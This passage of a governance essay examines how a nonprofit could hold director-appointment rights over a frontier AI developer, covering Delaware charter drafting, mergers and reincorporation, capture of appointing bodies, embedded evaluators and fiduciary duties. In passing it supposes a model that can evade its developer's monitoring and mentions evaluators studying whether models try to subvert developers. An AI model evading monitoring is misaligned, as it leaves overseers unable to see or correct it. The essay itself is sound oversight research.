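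Finally, Dunmore could hold consent rights, which prevent Pelham from taking certain decisions without Dunmore's approval. These rights suit irreversible decisions, such as publishing a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), because anyone can copy the weights once they are public. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control over an irreversible decision exists only if somebody can prevent it.

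Consent rights can be put in a charter or in a contract under section 122(18). *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis*, by the law firm Jones Day (2026), notes that the company's board decides what the stockholder must give in return, which may be simply to take some action or refrain from it. For example, Dunmore could promise to keep Pelham's test results confidential.

Consent rights are the most expensive of these powers. Lenders and investors want to know that a company can complete a deal it has agreed to. An outside veto makes that less certain, so they may offer less money or ask for a veto of their own. Anthropic's investors accepted unusual governance, but a weaker developer would have less room to bargain. A veto over a short list of named decisions would cost Pelham much less than a general veto.

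Vetoes and high thresholds can also cause deadlock. If deadlock on the board threatens the business with irreparable injury and the stockholders cannot resolve it, any stockholder may ask the Court of Chancery to appoint a custodian. A custodian's normal task is to keep the business running, so they might favour releasing a model that Dunmore's directors wanted to delay. Pelham's charter should therefore state what happens when the board cannot agree, and the natural rule for a dangerous model is that it stays unreleased.

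### Amendment, merger and reincorporation

A charter amendment is the most direct way to undo Dunmore's right. Dunmore's class vote protects the share's powers, but perhaps not the proportion of directors it can appoint. In *No Express Right, No Class Vote*, the law firm Reed Smith describes a Delaware Supreme Court case, *Dickey Clay*, in which a company increased its authorised Class A shares without a separate vote of the common stockholders. The court reasoned that a class's position relative to other classes is not one of its rights. By analogy, Pelham may be able to enlarge its board without Dunmore's consent unless the charter requires it, even if Dunmore's four seats out of seven become four out of thirteen.

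Even with that requirement, the defence works only if Dunmore is willing to refuse. Pelham could ask it to accept a larger board just before an important funding round, and Dunmore might agree rather than take the blame if the round failed.

Mergers are harder to guard against. Under Section 251 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter IX. Merger, Consolidation or Conversion*, a merger can rewrite the surviving company's whole charter. The merger normally needs approval from the board and from holders of a majority of the voting stock, with no separate vote for each class. Pelham could create an empty subsidiary and merge into it, and the surviving company would have the same business and a charter that does not mention Dunmore.

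Avatex, a Delaware company, tried something similar in April 1998. It planned to merge into a new subsidiary, Xetava, convert its preferred stock into Xetava common stock, and rename Xetava as Avatex. The preferred stockholders' protections would have disappeared with the old charter. That charter required the consent of two-thirds of one series of preferred stock for any harmful amendment or repeal, "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". In *Elliott Associates, LP v. Avatex Corp*, the Delaware Supreme Court held that those words gave the series a vote on the merger (Veasey, 1998). An earlier case involving Warner Communications had gone the other way because Warner's charter lacked those words.

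The wording of the right has to be exact. In *Matulich v. Aegis Communications Group*, the Delaware Supreme Court distinguished a right to consent to a merger from a right to vote on it, as the law firm Potter Anderson explains. A parent company can use a quick "short-form" merger if it owns 90% of each class of shares entitled to vote, and shares with only a right to consent did not count as such a class. Dunmore's share should therefore carry a vote.

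In a 2002 case before the Delaware Court of Chancery, the venture capital firm Benchmark tried to stop a merger that threatened its preferred stock. The other side argued that the bank CIBC, another investor, could waive Benchmark's protections. Pelham's charter should state that only Dunmore can waive the protections Dunmore holds.

Pelham could also leave Delaware. The charter of The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, required two-thirds of the voting power to change certain articles. In 2024 its board proposed to convert the company into a Nevada company with a different charter, and argued that a simple majority was enough. The chief executive controlled about 49% of the votes, so he needed very few other votes for a majority.

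In *Gunderson v. The Trade Desk, Inc.*, Fioravanti (2024) ruled for the company because the two-thirds rule covered formal amendments under section 242, and conversion is a separate procedure under section 266. The stockholder who sued had conceded that a merger would also have avoided the rule. According to the law firm Morris James, nobody appealed and the company reincorporated in Nevada.

Until 2022, conversion was almost impossible for a listed company because every share had to approve it, including non-voting shares. When Delaware lowered the requirement to a majority, it extended older companies' existing restrictions on mergers to conversions. This protection did not apply to The Trade Desk because its clause did not mention mergers. A company incorporated since August 2022 has to name conversion in its charter to restrict it.

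Dunmore's best defence is a class vote on any merger, consolidation, conversion or move to another state that would weaken its right. Courts enforce such clauses as written, so the clause might not cover a new procedure that Delaware creates later and the drafters did not foresee. Four firm votes on the board would be a second defence, because Pelham's directors would normally have to propose the transaction.

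### Moving the models and the staff

Pelham could move its work elsewhere without changing its charter. Section 271 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter X. Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up* requires a stockholder vote only when a company sells, leases or exchanges all or substantially all of its assets. *The Corporate Guide*, by the law firm Faegre Drinker, explains that courts ask whether the assets are quantitatively vital to the company, and whether the sale is out of the ordinary and substantially affects the company's existence and purpose. Selling Pelham's only advanced model would probably require a vote, but licensing it to a friendly company while still selling older models might not.

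A transfer to a subsidiary needs no stockholder vote unless the charter requires one. Under section 271, the subsidiary's assets still count as Pelham's while Pelham owns the whole subsidiary. If Pelham then sold some of the subsidiary's shares to an investor, those assets would no longer count as Pelham's, and the models would be under the subsidiary's board, on which Dunmore had no seats.

A right to consent to transfers of the models can work. Stream TV, a developer of glasses-free 3D screens, needed a vote of its Class B stockholders to dispose of substantially all of its "assets or intellectual property". After it defaulted on its loans, a committee of two outside directors agreed without that vote to transfer all its assets to a company set up by its lenders. Valihura (2022), in *Stream TV Networks, Inc. v. SeeCubic, Inc*, held for the Delaware Supreme Court that the vote was necessary,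 even though Stream had pledged the assets to those lenders.

Delaware has since narrowed this protection. A charter provision that took effect on or after August 1, 2023 covers certain transfers of pledged property to satisfy lenders only if it expressly includes them. Dunmore should therefore seek a vote before Pelham pledges its models as security for a loan, because Dunmore will have much less influence after a default. Its consent right should also expressly cover licences, transfers to subsidiaries, and sales of a subsidiary's shares.

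No consent right can stop Pelham's researchers from resigning together and starting again at another company, taking most of their knowledge with them. California, where many AI researchers work, does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Pelham could stop the researchers from taking its models and code, but they might soon be able to do without either.

### Delay, disuse and threats to leave

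Pelham could also obstruct Dunmore's right without removing it. A company's bylaws can set qualifications for directors, so Pelham could adopt a bylaw disqualifying anyone who has tested a competitor's models, and then spend months investigating Dunmore's candidate. The charter should list all the permitted qualifications and give Pelham a short deadline for objecting to a candidate.

If Dunmore sues for the seat and wins, the Court of Chancery can punish directors for contempt when they disobey its order, but the penalty on the company is at most $5,000. Dunmore should sue promptly because courts can reject late claims, as Hoggatt and colleagues report happened in the *Moelis* appeal.

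The main limit of a lawsuit is that Pelham could release the disputed model before the court ruled. A stronger clause would bar the board from approving a dangerous release while Pelham was wrongly keeping Dunmore's director out. The bar should not apply when Dunmore had failed to choose anyone, or Dunmore could stop every such release by leaving a seat empty.

Dunmore might also neglect to use its right. Finding good directors is slow, as the long vacancy among the Anthropic trust's seats suggests, and a nonprofit has other things to do. Pelham's charter could give Dunmore 60 days to fill a vacancy, after which Dunmore's remaining appointees on the board would choose somebody. This would keep the seat filled but would not ensure a good choice.

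Appointed directors may also attend every meeting and never challenge anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that a power to stop which nobody has used or tested "is a claim, not a fact". They want developers to publish how many decisions changed after a challenge, and to test that power in front of independent observers. Dunmore's directors could order a practice halt each year and time how long it takes to withdraw a model. The drill would expose technical problems and confusion about who is in charge, but it could not show whether the directors would act with billions of dollars at stake.

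Threats to leave are the hardest problem to solve by legal means. Employees can resign and investors can refuse to put in more money, as OpenAI's board learned in November 2023. Pelham could prepare by holding enough cash to survive a failed funding round, signing long contracts with several computing suppliers, and paying staff partly in shares they forfeit if they leave early. These measures are expensive, and a rival can compensate people for forfeited shares. An agreement with rivals not to hire Pelham's staff would probably break competition law.

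Dunmore's directors can reduce the danger by earning senior researchers' trust before a crisis and explaining their decisions promptly. They should also use their milder powers early, because few employees would resign over a four-week delay for more tests, but many might if the board suddenly dismissed a popular chief executive.

### When the appointing body is wrong

Every defence described so far also protects Dunmore when it is mistaken. Dunmore could come under the influence of a faction, a government or a rival developer, or it could appoint poor directors. If its staff misread a test, it might block a model that would help defend hospitals against cyberattacks. If Pelham's other stockholders cannot remove the right, they may have to live with such errors for years.

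The ordinary legal remedies apply only in narrow cases. Stockholders as a whole can remove an appointed director for cause, such as serious misconduct. The Court of Chancery can remove a director who has committed a felony connected with the job or whom a court has found disloyal, but only if the director acted in bad faith and removal is necessary to prevent irreparable harm. Honest bad judgement does not qualify. Even if a director were removed, Dunmore could appoint another with the same views.

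A sunset clause ends the appointment right on a set date, say after ten years, unless the parties renew it. It is simple and needs no proof that Dunmore has done wrong. But it may expire just as models become most dangerous, and in the final year managers could postpone a difficult decision until Dunmore's directors had gone. A better clause would end the right after a specific event, such as a national regulator gaining the power to stop dangerous releases.

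A supermajority override lets stockholders end the right at any time if enough of them agree. This can be much faster than waiting for a sunset clause to take effect, and a high threshold prevents a small group of angry investors from ending the right on their own. Its weakness is that the voters are often the people whose profits Dunmore is supposed to restrain.

Concentrated ownership can also distort the effect of the override threshold, as it might at Anthropic. If the override can't pass without a founder's votes, that founder could protect an incompetent appointing body in return for favours. Excluding the founder's votes would help. So would requiring two votes six months apart, although the delay would also keep a harmful body in place for longer.

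Outside review gives the decision to a party other than Dunmore or the stockholders, such as a panel of retired judges and technical experts, which could hear evidence and give reasons. This would work well for clear failures, such as a hidden payment from a rival or a seat left empty for a year, but less well for disputes over whether Dunmore was too cautious, because the panel would then be making the safety judgement itself. If Pelham's managers chose the panel, they would also gain influence over the body meant to check them.

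For a frontier developer, a combination seems best. A large majority of stockholders, not counting any founder's controlling block, could refer Dunmore to the panel but not dismiss it directly. If the panel found a serious failure, the right would pass to another AI safety organisation listed in the charter. Investors could then remove a bad appointing body without gaining seats for themselves. An event-based sunset could still end the right once public regulation had made it unnecessary.

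## Which organisation should hold the right, and who chooses its leaders

Pelham's charter could name a second AI safety organisation to take over if the Dunmore Institute failed, but somebody would have to choose that organisation's leaders too. An appointment right does little good, however well drafted, if the wrong people run the organisation that uses it.

### How an appointing body can change

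If Dunmore's directors choose their own successors, the board's priorities can gradually change, as Pelham's could, and whichever group gains control can then use Dunmore's right to appoint directors to change Pelham's board. Electing Dunmore's directors would not necessarily help, because if anyone could join Dunmore and vote, Pelham's investors could sign up hundreds of new members. If a government minister chose the directors, Dunmore's priorities could change after the next general election.

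Outsiders can also influence Dunmore without choosing its leaders. A donor who pays half its budget can decline to renew a grant. Pelham can offer Dunmore's researchers well-paid jobs, or give them less access to its models. Neither has to make a threat, because Dunmore's staff can work out what would please the people they depend on.

Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest testing whether a company has captured its supervisor by asking "who can fire the supervisor, and who pays the pension". They also accept that every supervisor needs a supervisor, and that there is no final one. A realistic aim is therefore to make an appointing body hard to take over and any attempt to do so visible.

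### Six possible appointing bodies

| Candidate | Expertise | Independence from the developer | Who can replace its leaders | Staying power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One existing safety nonprofit | Strong on AI, often weak on company boards | Depends on its donors and its need for access | Usually only its own board | Losing one large grant could close it |
| A panel of several nonprofits | Broader | Better, if the members have different donors | Each member's board | The panel can replace a member that closes |
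| A trust made for the purpose | Depends on the trustees | Good with its own money, poor if the developer picks the trustees | Usually the other trustees | Good |
| A government institute | Depends on its budget | Strong against companies, weak against ministers | Ministers, who answer to voters | Can change with each government |
| The developer's employees | Best knowledge of the models | Weak, because of their pay and shares | The employees | Lasts as long as the company |
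| A citizens' panel chosen by lot | Low without advisers | Strong, since nobody knows the members in advance | A new draw replaces them | Needs a permanent organiser |

An existing nonprofit could start quickly, with staff who already understand test results. The closest precedent is probably Open Philanthropy's former seat on OpenAI's board, though Open Philanthropy could not name a successor. Most AI safety nonprofits are small, and METR, for example, has about 35 employees (Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Finding and supporting several directors for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could take up much of the leaders' time at an organisation that size.

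A panel would spread this work and make capture harder. Suppose each of five organisations has a 20% chance of coming under Pelham's influence. If these chances are independent, the probability that Pelham influences at least three of the five is about 6%. But if all five rely on one donor and Pelham's influence would come through that donor, the probability is still 20%. The twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organisations that test AI, already cooperate on common standards, so a panel is practical, though it is more doubtful that its members would be independent of one another.

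Anthropic set up a trust for the purpose, and Meta did something similar for its Oversight Board, which rules on disputed Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta funds a trust and appoints its trustees, and the trust funds and manages a separate company that employs the board's members on contract (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, *How to design an AI ethics board*). A trust of this kind has no other work to distract its trustees. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) call Anthropic's trust "genuinely innovative" but criticise its secrecy. They are members of the Oversight Board, so they have an interest in the general model.

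A trust's first members matter a great deal because they usually choose the later ones. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a special formation committee choose them, as one did for Meta's Oversight Board. The first appointments can go wrong. Google closed its board of outside advisers on AI a week after announcing it, following an employee petition against two controversial members.

A government institute has a better claim to act for the public than any private body. Gyges argues that real oversight has to come from the state, because a company cannot opt out of state oversight. Rosenbacke and colleagues also think that lasting oversight needs a law. Neither proposes letting a government institute appoint directors, which would be risky because a government that wants a developer's models for its armed forces could appoint directors who would relax the company's limits on military use.

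In *Ethical and Safe AI Development* (2025), the sociologist Isabelle Ferreras argues that AI workers should help choose their companies' leaders because they are the real experts and learn about problems long before regulators do. She proposes giving a company two chambers, one elected by investors and one by workers. Together they would choose the top managers, and each could veto major strategic decisions. Large German companies already give workers' representatives half the seats on their supervisory boards, but the investors' side chooses the chair, who has the deciding vote.

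Ferreras is right about what employees know, but her argument is weaker on how they would use that knowledge, because a safety delay can cost them money and OpenAI's staff backed their chief executive in 2023. Employees would be more useful as one of several groups with a say, or as a source of warnings for directors whom somebody else appoints.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore has defended assemblies chosen by lot as a way to make laws, and the technology researcher Aviv Ovadya has proposed them for public decisions about AI. To adapt this idea to company directors, an organiser might invite 10,000 people at random, select 100 volunteers who match the population in age, income and region, and ask them to interview candidates over several weekends. A developer could hardly win over the members beforehand. But whoever wrote the shortlist and briefed the members would have great influence,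 and the assembly could not reconvene overnight to replace a director who had resigned in a crisis. It would be better suited to choosing the trustees of a permanent body.

A trust with its own money seems the best holder of the right, provided the developer does not choose the trustees. Each of the other five candidates could help choose the trustees.

### Why an organisation that tests models is a difficult choice

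METR and similar organisations know more about dangerous models than almost anyone else outside the developers, which is a reason to let them appoint directors. But if Dunmore both tested Pelham's models and chose Pelham's directors, its testing would partly be a judgement of its own appointees. Suppose those directors approve a training run in April, and in June Dunmore's testers find that the resulting model can evade Pelham's monitoring. A frank report would embarrass the directors and the people who chose them. Even if the testers wrote one, readers might wonder whether they had left anything out.

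Finance has strict rules to keep auditors independent of their clients. Under US Securities and Exchange Commission rules, an audit firm is not independent if it audits its own work or acts as part of its client's management. It also may not search for candidates for the client's board. At a listed company, a committee of independent directors hires the auditor and sets its fee. Dunmore would reverse this relationship by having the inspector choose the directors who receive its reports.

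Failures in other industries show why independence matters. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions of dollars, and that Andersen approved its accounts before both firms collapsed. They also cite the Boeing 737 MAX, which Boeing partly checked itself on the regulator's behalf. Two crashes of the aircraft killed 346 people. NASA takes a safer approach by having a separate team, with its own managers and budget, check software that could endanger astronauts.

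Even an organisation that only grades published policies would face the problem. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve developers' safety policies against 65 criteria, including board oversight. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. If SaferAI had chosen Anthropic's directors, readers could reasonably have doubted that ranking.

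Testing also depends on cooperation. Engineers may speak less freely to a tester whose employer could help dismiss their chief executive, and Pelham might restrict access for the same reason. But excluding every tester would deprive the appointing body of much of the available expertise. Under the finance rules, an auditor may comment on a candidate's competence for a financial post if the client asks. As a similar compromise, testers could advise a trust on whether a candidate understands AI, without voting on the choice.

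### Evaluators who can see but cannot vote

Two developers now let outside testers work inside the company. These embedded evaluators have no say over who sits on the board, but they can see much more than an ordinary outsider. Anthropic announced the first such team on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team consists of six METR employees who use company equipment and internal tools. OpenAI followed on November 16 with four organisations, introduced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

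| Evaluator and developer | What the evaluator can see or study | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Access similar to an employee's | Its own conclusions, with redactions that Anthropic may require |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, to learn whether models try to subvert their developers | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
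| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Its findings, with possible redactions and delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | A report on released models only |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Findings as the work progresses, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

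Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic can still redact much of the evidence for them. In November, METR assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had affected its report, and it listed the evidence it could and could not discuss. The public therefore knows roughly what is missing but has to trust METR's judgement of it.

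OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affected its conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's September promise to give outsiders the same access as employees.

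*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. The pilot lasts six weeks, and Transluce takes no payment for it. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant its requests for more access, but Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refuses.

An embedded evaluator can tell the public things that a director would normally have to keep confidential, but can only report that a release looks dangerous, whereas a director can vote to stop it. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that bank supervisors, whom Anthropic cites as a model, do not depend on the bank for their pay. These supervisors can also move from questions to warnings to orders, and can eventually freeze a product. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount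 to much" if the findings have little influence on real decisions. Gyges adds that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

The two approaches work better together. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt releases. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee. It therefore supplies the evidence, and people with authority over the company decide how to respond. Anthropic's trustees could probably ask to see METR's redacted evidence, because they are allowed to request information relevant to the trust's purpose.

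Pelham could go further by giving Dunmore's directors every evaluator's unredacted report and requiring managers to get those directors' consent before ending an evaluator's contract. In that case, the evaluators should come from an organisation other than Dunmore.

### Ties of money and career

Many AI safety organisations have financial ties to the companies they might have to restrain. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* gives unusually clear figures. In 2025, Transluce received 32% of its revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations, and nothing from the companies themselves. These figures exclude donations from people who had already left the companies when they gave.

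METR refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges thinks could be worth millions of dollars. It also received $10 million from a programme at RAND that Coefficient Giving had funded. Coefficient's main funders are investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that Coefficient expected the money to reach METR, but admits to having no proof.

The size of those funders' stake is uncertain. Coefficient's main funders are Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, whose foundation is Good Ventures. Kevin Bass, a critic of Anthropic, wrote on X that Good Ventures held Anthropic stock worth $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about sixteen months later, but he gave no independent confirmation (Bass, 2026). Anthropic's shares opened 34% above their offer price in November. If Bass's second figure is roughly right, a rise of that size would add about $2.6 billion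 to the stake.

Anthropic's listing also makes it easier for its investors and staff to turn shares into donations, although they may have to wait before selling. If even a small part of what the founders have pledged to give away goes to AI safety, Anthropic's share price could soon affect the budgets of many organisations in the field. That would not give Anthropic control of their work, and Bass goes too far in claiming that METR is on the company's payroll. But an organisation would have an incentive not to delay a Claude model if the delay reduced its donors' wealth. Donors could weaken this incentive by selling the shares and investing the money in a broad fund.

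People also move between these organisations. Holden Karnofsky, who held Open Philanthropy's seat at OpenAI, now works at Anthropic, where his wife is president. METR split off from the Alignment Research Center, which Open Philanthropy funded. The centre's founder, Paul Christiano, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, and METR assesses OpenAI's models. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would bar METR from auditing Anthropic.

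In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traces similar links across the AI Evaluator Forum. For example, the head of Guidelight, one of the forum's members, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and worked for a charity that funds AI safety. A commercial evaluator can have even closer ties to a developer. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire refused.

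Giving the right to a public body would not remove conflicts of interest. Ahmed (2026) reports in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that the United Nations acknowledged such conflicts on its AI panel after an investigation into the panel's links with funders of OpenAI and Anthropic.

None of these ties proves that anyone changed a finding. Some are almost unavoidable, since few people understand frontier models and most of them learned at a developer or with a safety funder's support. METR's own policy is to ask whether a reasonable outsider who knew about a conflict would trust its assessment materially less. An appointing body should meet a stricter test because its decisions are harder to check. Another laboratory can often repeat a model test, but there is no way to find out whether a less conflicted body would have chosen a better director.

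### Objections to giving safety organisations the choice

Some critics doubt that AI safety organisations have the business judgement to choose directors. Few of them have run a large company, and a poor director could mishandle an acquisition or a cash shortage. But an appointing body does not have to run the company. It can hire a search firm, and it can choose experienced executives, as Anthropic's trust did with Reed Hastings and Vas Narasimhan. It can also learn from other industries. Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve developers against criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and seven scored zero on the involvement of internal auditors. Inexperience is less of a concern when the appointing body fills a minority of seats, since its mistakes would then do less damage.

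The objection that Dunmore lacks a public mandate is harder to answer. Voters did not choose Dunmore, and its staff may have unusual views about how much risk is worth taking. Voters did not choose Pelham's founders or investors either, who currently decide how much risk everyone else faces, but this shows only that Dunmore would be no less legitimate than they are. Yoshino and Lemos argue that overseers should come from different regions and cultures, because AI affects people everywhere. Appointing bodies could also let public institutions choose some of their trustees, and any legislature could replace the arrangement with a law.

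AI safety organisations also disagree with one another. Some want governments to license frontier developers or stop them from building more powerful models, while others work with developers to make their models safer. A panel of such organisations could argue for months over what a company should do. Choosing a director is easier, because people who disagree about policy can still agree that a candidate is honest, informed and hard to intimidate. Bak-Coleman makes almost the opposite criticism, that the same donors and careers have made these organisations too alike. If he is right, some disagreement among them would be healthy.

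Finally, a respected safety organisation could make a developer look more trustworthy than it is. Gyges calls the plan to embed METR a "fig leaf" and thinks it could be an attempt to avoid real oversight. Customers and politicians might see Dunmore's name on Pelham's board papers and assume that someone had checked everything. The risk is greatest with a single seat, because the company gets nearly as much good publicity from one seat as from four and gives up far less control.

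Dunmore could reduce the risk by stating publicly which decisions its directors can and cannot stop. Apollo Research similarly negotiated permission from OpenAI to explain the limits on its work. Dunmore could also refuse a right too weak to matter. Once it had accepted, however, it could leave in protest only by giving up its seats, so it should settle these terms at the start.

### Rules that would help

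Several rules could make an appointing body harder to capture. Each has a cost.

| Rule | How it helps | Cost or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed terms, with removal only for serious misconduct | Trustees can make unpopular choices without losing their places | A weak trustee stays until the term ends |
| Disclosure of money, jobs and family ties | Outsiders can see conflicts and object | It reveals a conflict without removing it |
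| A ban on money from developers, their staff and their investors | It removes the most obvious source of pressure | It excludes many of the field's current donors |
| Rotating appointers | No single group can choose most of the trustees | The trustees may work together less well |
| Published reasons for each appointment | Others can judge whether the body follows its own criteria | Some candidates may not want public scrutiny |

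Fixed terms should be long and non-renewable. Members of Meta's Oversight Board serve three years and may renew twice, which gives whoever decides on renewal some influence over them. A single term of five or six years would avoid this and protect trustees much better than the one-year terms at Anthropic's trust. Schuett and colleagues add that nobody should be able to remove members for the substance of their decisions.

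Disclosure rules are often less thorough than they look. The AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs, published AEF-1, its standard for independent evaluations, in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 does not cover recent jobs at a developer, past consulting or pending job offers, and that it lets donors keep their stakes in AI companies secret. Transluce's own policy is stricter in some respects. It bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer, including through a spouse, from evaluating that developer's systems. An appointing body should copy that rule and close the gaps Bak-Coleman describes.

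A complete ban on funding would be expensive for a testing organisation such as Transluce, which would have lost 38% of its 2025 revenue. An appointing body needs far less money because it has only a few trustees and a small staff. A $50 million endowment that paid out 4% a year would give it $2 million. By comparison, Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

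Pelham could even provide the endowment, as long as it could never take the money back. Yoshino and Lemos recommend irrevocable funding for this reason. The endowment should hold no shares in AI companies. Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer a pooled fund for evaluators, which every participating developer pays into and an independent manager runs. A pool would suit a body that appointed directors at several developers, but each company could still threaten to stop contributing.

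The most direct way to settle who chooses the leaders would be to have several bodies take turns. Suppose a trust has five trustees with staggered five-year terms, so that one leaves each year. A university, an engineering academy, a consumer group, a government institute and a citizens' panel take turns choosing the replacement, so each would have chosen one of the trustees serving at any time. A developer that captured one of these bodies would gain one vote in five, and even a developer that captured all five would have to wait three years for a majority. Testing organisations could advise all five bodies without taking a turn themselves.

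Whenever the trust appoints or removes a director, it should publish its reasons, any conflicts of interest it knew about, and how each trustee voted. It could keep the names of unsuccessful candidates private. It should also explain why any seat stays empty for more than a few months, because a captured or timid trust can do as much harm by leaving seats empty as by appointing bad directors.

A final rule would make trustees wait before they can work for a developer. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend a waiting period for supervisors, and OpenAI's terms for embedded evaluators include "cool off periods". A two-year wait would make it harder to recruit young researchers, who may want to work at a developer later. It would matter less to people near the end of their careers, who may be better trustees anyway.

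## What appointed directors owe, and what they may tell the body that chose them

In Delaware, an appointed director owes fiduciary duties to the company and its stockholders, and none to the appointing body. The Dunmore Institute can choose directors for Pelham who share its concerns, give them its research and replace them if they disappoint it, but the directors must decide for themselves how to vote.

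### Loyalty to the company

The classic case on divided loyalty is *Weinberger v. UOP*, which Delaware's Supreme Court decided in 1983. According to LexPlug's *Weinberger v. UOP, Inc*, two officers of UOP's parent company, Signal, sat on UOP's board and concluded in a study that a price of up to $24 for each of UOP's minority shares would be good for Signal. UOP's outside directors did not know this when they approved a sale of those shares to Signal at $21 each. The newsletter Deal Lawyers (2010) cites the case for the rule that a director who sits on two boards owes full duties to both companies.

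An employee of Dunmore who sat on Pelham's board could easily end up in a similar position. Suppose Dunmore's researchers find a serious flaw in a Pelham model and plan to announce it at a conference next month. A director who knows about the flaw probably has to tell Pelham's board now, even if Dunmore would rather wait. Dunmore could avoid most such conflicts by appointing people who hold no other post with it.

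FindLaw's *In re Trados* (2013) describes how the board of a translation software company, which included several directors chosen by venture capital funds, sold the company for $60 million. The funds and other preferred stockholders received $52.2 million, managers received $7.8 million and the common stockholders received nothing. Because most of the directors were not disinterested and independent, the defendants had to prove that the deal was fair. They succeeded because the common stock had been worth nothing before the sale. Morris James concludes that directors elected by preferred stockholders must protect the common stock or risk liability. Dunmore's special share would likewise let it choose directors without making them its agents.

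A director who promised to vote as Dunmore instructed would therefore breach their duty, even if the instructions were sensible. But a court would not assume that a director had made such a promise. Under section 144 of the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, being chosen by an interested party is not in itself evidence that a director is biased. A stockholder would need more than that to show bias, such as an email from Dunmore ordering its directors to block a release. So Dunmore should send its directors evidence and arguments rather than orders, and avoid threatening to remove them over a particular vote.

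### The balancing duty in practice

In a conventional company, these duties can prevent directors from putting the public first. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at UC Berkeley, argues that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing Elon Musk's very high offer, even if they had thought he was the wrong owner. Under what Delaware courts call the *Revlon* rule, after a 1986 case, a board that sells control of a company must seek the best price for its stockholders.

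The rule does not apply in that form to a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance stockholders' interests with its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. Cook (2026) established this in *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P.*, the Court of Chancery's first ruling on such directors' duties. Stockholders of MPower, which lends to international students, had sued over a rescue by two lenders, which a committee of three directors had approved. Cook held that a duty to get the best price would conflict with the duty to balance these interests. He left open whether a court should still check that the balance was reasonable when control of such a company changes hands.

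The stockholders lost under the lenient test in section 365(b), which protects almost any balancing decision by informed and disinterested directors. They conceded that the committee was disinterested but complained that it had not searched hard enough for a better deal. That complaint concerned only their own financial interests, and Cook wrote that they had to address all three interests to show that the directors were uninformed. He compared a decision bad enough to fail the test with corporate waste, where a company would "literally have to get nothing whatsoever for what it gave".

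Suppose Dunmore's directors must decide whether to delay a Pelham model by two months, at a cost of $400 million. The law protects them well, whichever way they vote, if they have studied the test results, asked what the delay will cost and considered who might be harmed. A director who thinks only about safety takes a greater legal risk than one who asks about the cost and still votes for the delay.

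Pelham's charter could make the duty stricter. Under section 365(c), if a director without a conflict of interest fails to balance the three interests, the failure does not count as disloyalty or bad faith under the rules on personal liability and indemnity unless the charter provides otherwise. Pelham could make it count for decisions about dangerous models, though good candidates might then refuse to serve. On safety and security issues, OpenAI's charter instead requires directors to consider only the mission.

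Very few people can enforce the duty in court. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* states that directors owe no duty to the people who benefit from the company's public purpose or are affected by its conduct. Someone harmed by a Pelham model might sue Pelham on other grounds, but could not sue its directors for striking the wrong balance. Under section 367, only stockholders who meet the 2% or $2 million threshold can do that. A stock-market listing makes it much easier for stockholders to sue. If Pelham were worth $500 billion, they would need shares worth $10 billion (2%) while it was unlisted, but only $2 million (0.0004%) once it was listed.

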